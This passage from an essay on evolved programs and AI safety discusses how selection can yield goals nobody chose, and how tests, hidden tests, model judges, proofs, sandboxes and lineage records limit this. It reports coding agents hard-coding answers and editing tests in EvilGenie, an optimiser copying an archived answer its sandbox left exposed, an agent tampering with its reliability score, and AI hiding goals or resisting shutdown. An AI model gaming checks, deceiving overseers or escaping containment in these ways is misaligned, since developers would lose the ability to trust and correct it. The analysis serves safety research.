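This prediction is more specific than the argument from selection to unchosen goals, which leaves open what the goal will be. It resembles an earlier claim by Yudkowsky and colleagues that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would have values that maximise their own reproduction. Contraception is a reason to doubt the strongest version of that claim, since evolution produced people who mostly do not try to have as many children as possible. But selection continues after conditions change. If AI systems copied themselves for many generations in the same environment, those whose goals happened to lead to more copies would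 become more common.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy the minimal conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody plans which individuals reproduce. Dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness in many dogs, because breeders have selected them for meekness and obedience and may never let an aggressive dog reproduce.

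Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition is blind in the relevant sense. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has many more uses and its developers understand less of how it works. They stress that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since an army could select AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders have selected dogs to fight.

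This is a good reply to the claim that competition alone leads to selfishness. It is a much weaker reply to the argument that selection can produce goals nobody chose, because breeders also select by what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich mention that some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene, even though the breeders fully controlled reproduction and nobody had selected for poison.

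Boudry and Friederich's answer to the worry about deception has a similar gap. The worry is that an AI that understood its situation might hide its selfishness to survive selection. They answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks has to explain. But an agent could have a reason to hide any goal that its designers would want to remove. For example, an AI that cared only about collecting keys would collect fewer if somebody replaced it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this kind of reasoning aside because it does not depend on natural selection.

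Domestication is a weaker safeguard against unwelcome traits in evolved programs than in commercial AI models. A company can test a model before release and retrain it if it finds an unwelcome trait. Programs in a genetic programming run also count as domesticated, but nobody looks at most of them, so aggression is a disadvantage only if the fitness score penalises it. In a world like Tierra, no breeder chooses which programs reproduce.

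Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources, many generations of competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the outcome less Darwinian, but people would not necessarily have chosen the goals of the systems doing the planning.

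### Is human evolution a good guide?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a different objection in essays published in 2023. He argued that human evolution is weak evidence of how trained neural networks will behave. Evolution selected genomes, which set up a brain and its innate rewards, but it could not correct what each person then learned. Gradient training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts the parameters that produce the network's behaviour.

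Pope also questions what the human examples illustrate. Our ancestors never tasted ice cream, while people today learn to like it because their innate reward system responds when they eat it. In Pope's view, an ancestor and a modern person are like two networks trained separately on different data, rather than one network trained in one environment and used in another. The corresponding mistake in AI would be to reward a network for behaviour that nobody wants, which developers can try to avoid.

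This weakens the comparison between contraception and a trained network. It also gives a reason to think that developers have more influence over which goal arises in gradient training, since they can correct behaviour throughout. But it does not weaken the claim that different goals can produce the same behaviour in the tested conditions. The agent that ignored the coin learned the wrong goal even though gradient training adjusted its own parameters using a correct reward, so the case for goal misgeneralisation no longer depends on an analogy with humans.

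Pope's objection applies only partly to evolved programs. When evolution selects a fixed program, such as a robot controller that does not learn, it acts directly on what produces the behaviour. In this respect, the process resembles gradient training more than human evolution. But the feedback is much less informative, because a controller typically gets only one score for a whole trial.

The objection hardly applies to evolved learners. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited a fixed sense of what was good and learned the rest during their lives, and selection could not directly change what an individual had learned. Clune's proposal to evolve learning algorithms has the same two levels, evolution and learning. An evolutionary route to AGI would probably need both, because an AGI has to keep learning. Human evolution is therefore a closer precedent for that route than for the networks Pope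 was defending.

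## What designers can still control

Although the search determines an evolved program's instructions, its designers choose which instructions are available, which tests are used to pick the winner, what proof they require before using the program, and what it can access while it runs. For a small program, these choices can determine its behaviour even if nobody knows why its parts are there.

### Restricting what can evolve

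A search can only return programs from the set it searches, so the surest way to prevent a behaviour is to exclude from that set whatever could produce it. If the available instructions cannot delete files, no candidate can get a perfect score by deleting the answers.

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, wrote most of each program's structure by hand. Their task was mutual exclusion, in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each process loops through four stages: doing other work, asking for the resource, using it and releasing it. Genetic programming generated only the code for asking and releasing, using a short list of instructions and a few shared bits. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, left even less to the search. They fixed the mathematical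 form of a spacecraft controller and used the search only to set its numbers, so every candidate was a formula that engineers knew how to analyse.

Restrictions also exclude good solutions. Gordon and Bentley note in *On Evolvable Hardware* that some engineers treat components as perfect digital gates because they need a smaller space to search, although the real components are analogue amplifiers. Thompson's tone discriminator could not have evolved under that rule. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured a similar loss on puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids. A language model that just predicted the answer solved 28 tasks that no program-writing method solved. Only seven tasks were solved exclusively by methods that had to supply an explanation.

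Restricting the parts that evolution can use becomes a greater handicap as the range of tasks grows. Zhang and colleagues let their self-modifying agents write Python because it can express any computation, so the choice of language rules out almost nothing. An agent that has to learn unfamiliar tasks needs something about as flexible. Even when designers restrict the parts, they can predict little about what the parts can do together. Ray chose every instruction in Tierra, and parasitic programs still evolved.

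### Wider test conditions

Thompson's tone discriminator depended on one patch of one chip and a ten-degree range of temperatures because he had scored circuits only under those conditions. He addressed this problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). The later work evolved circuits on several chips and at several temperatures.

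The designer also has to decide how to combine the results from different chips. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on four chips and 0.5 on a fifth, while another scores 0.88 on all five. A search that averages the scores will select the first circuit, whose average is 0.9, despite its poor result on the fifth chip. A search that uses each circuit's worst score will select the second, because 0.88 is higher than 0.5.

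Designers can also use faults as test conditions. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson proposed making fault tolerance part of the task rather than adding spare components, as engineers normally do. One evolved robot controller had 32 bits of memory and a few other parts, and it tolerated a memory bit stuck at 0 or 1. There are 64 such faults, two for each bit, so a designer can test them all.

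The alternative is to let a circuit fail and then evolve it again. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this as a way to keep electronics working on space missions, where temperatures can fall below −220 °C or rise above 470 °C. However, the repaired circuit is new, and nobody has validated it. Gordon and Bentley report that critical control systems therefore could not realistically evolve in flight, and that researchers concentrated on less critical systems such as sensors.

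Wider testing would also have helped with the agent that ignored the coin. If the coin had moved around during training, running to the right-hand end would often have scored badly. But the designer has to know what to vary, and nobody would have thought to list the soldering iron that affected one of Layzell's oscillators. Even ten features with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations. If an agent can recognise a test, adding more tests that it can recognise may not help at all.

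### Hidden tests, reviewers and model judges

Designers can also check results in ways hidden from the search. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared several such checks on coding agents. The agents did not come from an evolutionary search, but they had the same incentive to satisfy a test instead of solving the problem. Each agent had ten minutes to solve a hard programming-contest problem in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit any of these files. The researchers withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents.

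The hidden tests were poor at detecting cheats and shortcuts. Of the fourteen submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were cheats and three were shortcuts that could not work in general. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed a special case. Three more shortcuts passed every test because the hidden tests came from the same weak collection as the visible ones.

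Language models did better as judges. Given only the problem and the submitted program, GPT-5 caught all the known cheating on the 145 clearly stated problems and raised one false alarm. But there were only 12 known cases among 308 submissions, and people checked few of the submissions that no method had flagged. The judges made more mistakes on nine problems whose tests were faulty. One of these problems could be solved with any pair of numbers that met certain conditions, but for one input the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of the nine faulty problems and on one of the 145 clearly stated ones, so repairing the tests may prevent more cheating than a better detector would catch.

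Gabor and colleagues expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large programs with complicated aims, and they cite other work in which judges did substantially worse on real software. Evolution also makes reliable judging harder because it tests so many candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 cheats, a search through 30,000 will contain three cheats on average, and a judge that independently catches each with 90% probability has a 26% chance of missing at least one. If the judge's verdict is also part of the score, selection will favour whatever kind of cheating the judge fails to recognise. Judging only the finalists avoids this feedback, but the judge may then reject all of them.

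Human reviewers who come in at the end have the same advantage, but they can read very little of what a search produces. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 submissions by hand. An AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, which have to be filtered automatically before people see any of them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that patching a score tends, for a structural reason, to shift the gaming to things nobody has been measuring.

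### Evolving programs that pass a proof

Tests check only some of a program's behaviour, while a proof can cover all of it. Katz and Peled used model checking, in which software explores every state that a finite system can reach. For mutual exclusion, their most important requirement was that the two processes never use the resource together. They also required that a process that asks for the resource eventually gets it.

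A verdict of only correct or incorrect would not let evolution favor the better of two incorrect programs, so the checker gave each requirement one of four grades. The lowest meant that no possible run of the program satisfied the requirement, and the highest meant that every run did. A candidate got no credit for letting processes in until it had satisfied the rule that kept them apart. Otherwise, a program that always let every process in could have scored well.

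Each search started with 150 random programs and ran for up to 2,000 rounds. Many runs first found a method in which one process could wait forever. In one such run, one mutation added a line and another changed a loop's condition, which produced a correct solution much like one Edsger Dijkstra published in 1965. The system also found two methods arguably simpler than the best-known textbook one.

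For short programs without loops, Katz and Peled replaced the model checker with a solver, software that searches for an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. If no such input exists, the program is correct for every input of the given size. Otherwise, the input it finds becomes a new test for later candidates. They used this method to evolve a program that averages two whole numbers, rounding down, without producing a number too large to store. The table shows what successive candidates return if the largest number the computer can store is 255.

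| Candidate | Average of 200 and 100 | Average of 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers, then halve | 22 (wrong) | 4 |
| Halve each number, then add | 150 | 3 (wrong) |
| (X AND Y) + half of (X XOR Y) | 150 | 4 |

The first candidate fails because 300 overflows and becomes 44. The second drops a half from each number when both are odd, so its result is one too low. The third adds the binary digits that the numbers share to half the value of the digits in which they differ, and the solver proved it correct. Feldt's brake controllers also exploited overflow, but here the solver searched for it. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) describes a similar loop in which several methods, including genetic programming, propose candidates in parallel. In the genetic programming method, a program's fitness is the number of collected inputs it handles correctly.

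These guarantees are possible only for fairly simple programs. A model checker can verify a sorting program for a list of fixed length, but no general method can verify it for every length. Katz and Peled therefore accepted larger programs on strong evidence instead of proof, and evolved the test cases alongside the programs to strengthen that evidence. With this method they found an error in a published protocol for coordinating processes and corrected it by changing one line.

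Designers can also check each answer instead of proving the program correct. *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) adds a formal specification and a solver to OpenEvolve, so that an evolved program gets credit only for valid solutions. If the solver stays in place after the search, a faulty program may fail to produce an answer, but it cannot get an invalid one accepted.

Jain and colleagues made proof a condition of winning. Each candidate was a controller together with a certificate, a function V that is large when the spacecraft is far from its target state and small when it is close. For docking, the checker had to confirm that every one-second step shrinks V by at least a fixed factor ρ, which is less than 1:

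V(next state) ≤ ρ · V(current state)

After n steps, V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. If ρ is 0.8 and V has to fall to 1/5,000 of its starting value, the spacecraft is guaranteed to dock within 39 steps. The search was designed to minimise this guaranteed time, so it improved the guarantee and not just performance in simulation.

In a controlled experiment, every run that retained certified candidates produced new certified designs, and no run without that rule did. The researchers could certify only two of the 9,399 controllers from the unverified search. A designer who wants a provable system therefore probably has to select for provability from the start. The proofs also depend on the model of the spacecraft. In a second task, pursuing a moving target, the methods ranked differently when the researchers used a more exact description of motion between time steps. Jain and colleagues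 note that the proof checker cannot check intent, so people still have to review the theorem's statement.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proving properties of software took too much work for most programs, whoever wrote them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

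The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements covering all allowed inputs, then proved them for 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that needed about 64 megabytes of input to appear.

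People wrote these libraries, but the method does not require human authors. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof. Kleppmann would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handcrafted code without one. The same reasoning applies to evolved code, which limits the claim that selection gives designers less control than writing does. If someone can state a required property and prove that the program has it, how the program was produced doesn't matter for that property.

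However, the proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a modelled version of Linux, and they mostly rule out crashes. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture could still meet a requirement not to crash.

### What a specification can say

Sorting shows how much a complete specification can achieve. For every list a, the program must stop and return a list b such that

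- b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, so b is in order
- every value occurs exactly as often in b as in a, so b is a rearrangement of a.

The empty list that GenProg's program returned meets the first condition and fails the second. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both, so no wrong answer can score well.

A proof can show that a sorting program works even on lists that nobody will ever test. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to try. Insertion sort, for example, takes one item at a time and places it in the output before the first larger item, or at the end if there is none. The output starts empty, so it is in order and contains exactly the items taken so far. Each insertion keeps both of these true, so they are still true after the last item, however long the list is. An evolved program may need a much messier proof, but a proof checker will accept any valid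 one.

No comparable specification exists for "acts in people's interests". A formal version would have to define people, their interests and what counts as serving them, and include a rule for when two people's interests conflict. It would also need a model of the world accurate enough to predict the results of each action. Philosophers and economists have not agreed on the definitions, and nobody has such a model. A designer could substitute something measurable, such as high ratings from users, but an agent can earn high ratings by flattering people, so a proof that it maximises ratings would not show that it acts in their interests.

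Designers can still specify parts of an agent's behavior. They might prove that its software never writes outside one folder or never sends a payment above a set limit. These rules are useful, but an agent could obey all of them and still give harmful advice. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) predicts that researchers in computer systems will spend more of their time formulating problems as AI takes over finding the solutions. Formulating the problem takes two lines for a sorting program, but it may be the hardest part of building a general agent.

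Schmidhuber's Gödel machine shows what would remain unsolved even if proofs were easy to find. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, knowledge about its environment and a utility function, typically the total reward expected over its remaining lifetime. One part searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

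Requiring a proof before each rewrite would rule out changes that only appear to help. It would also rule out many useful changes that the machine cannot prove with the axioms and computing time it has. The proof shows only that a rewrite is better according to the utility function someone supplied. If that function rewards the wrong thing, each proved rewrite makes the machine better at getting it, and nothing in the current function would lead the machine to correct the error unless the function counts it as one.

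Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with tests in their Darwin Gödel Machine because the value of a change depends on facts that no practical set of axioms contains. A new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another, depending on how its language model was trained. Tests made self-improvement practical, but reintroduced the gaps that any finite set of tests leaves.

### Containment and records

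Designers who cannot prove what a program will do can still limit the damage it might cause. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes, which cut a program off from the rest of the computer, and people supervised the experiments. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were one of the few parts of the system that people had written and agents could not change. Zhang and colleagues suggest making these rules modifiable in future work, which would remove that limit on the agents.

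A sandbox blocks only the routes its builders know about. When Jain and colleagues let language models run whole searches, they kept the evaluator, the count of attempts and the audit trail out of the models' reach. Even so, one optimiser read an archived answer that its sandbox had left accessible. The proof checker still blocked invalid designs, but it could not distinguish a design the optimiser had found from one it had copied. In hardware, engineers can surround an evolved circuit with a simpler one that detects when the evolved circuit fails and resets it. They may be able to verify the simpler circuit formally even if they cannot explain the evolved one, provided they know what counts as a failure.

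Stored lineages help people find out where a behaviour came from. Engineers studying Thompson's tone discriminator went back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. Its parent did not respond to frequency, although the two circuits differed only slightly and had identical logic diagrams. This helped rule out one explanation of how the circuit worked. In a line of 64 ancestors, six well-chosen tests are enough to find where a trait first appeared, as long as no later change removed it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's records revealed which agent had tampered with its own reliability score. Such records are less informative when a behaviour comes from the language model, because a history of code changes does not show why the model acts as it does.

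A sorting program needs only a list to work on and somewhere to put the result, so it works just as well in a very tight sandbox. An agent that runs a laboratory or manages a company's accounts needs equipment, passwords and a network connection, and each of these is a way out of the sandbox. Designers could deny a general agent all of them and only let it answer questions, but its answers would still affect the world through the people who acted on them.
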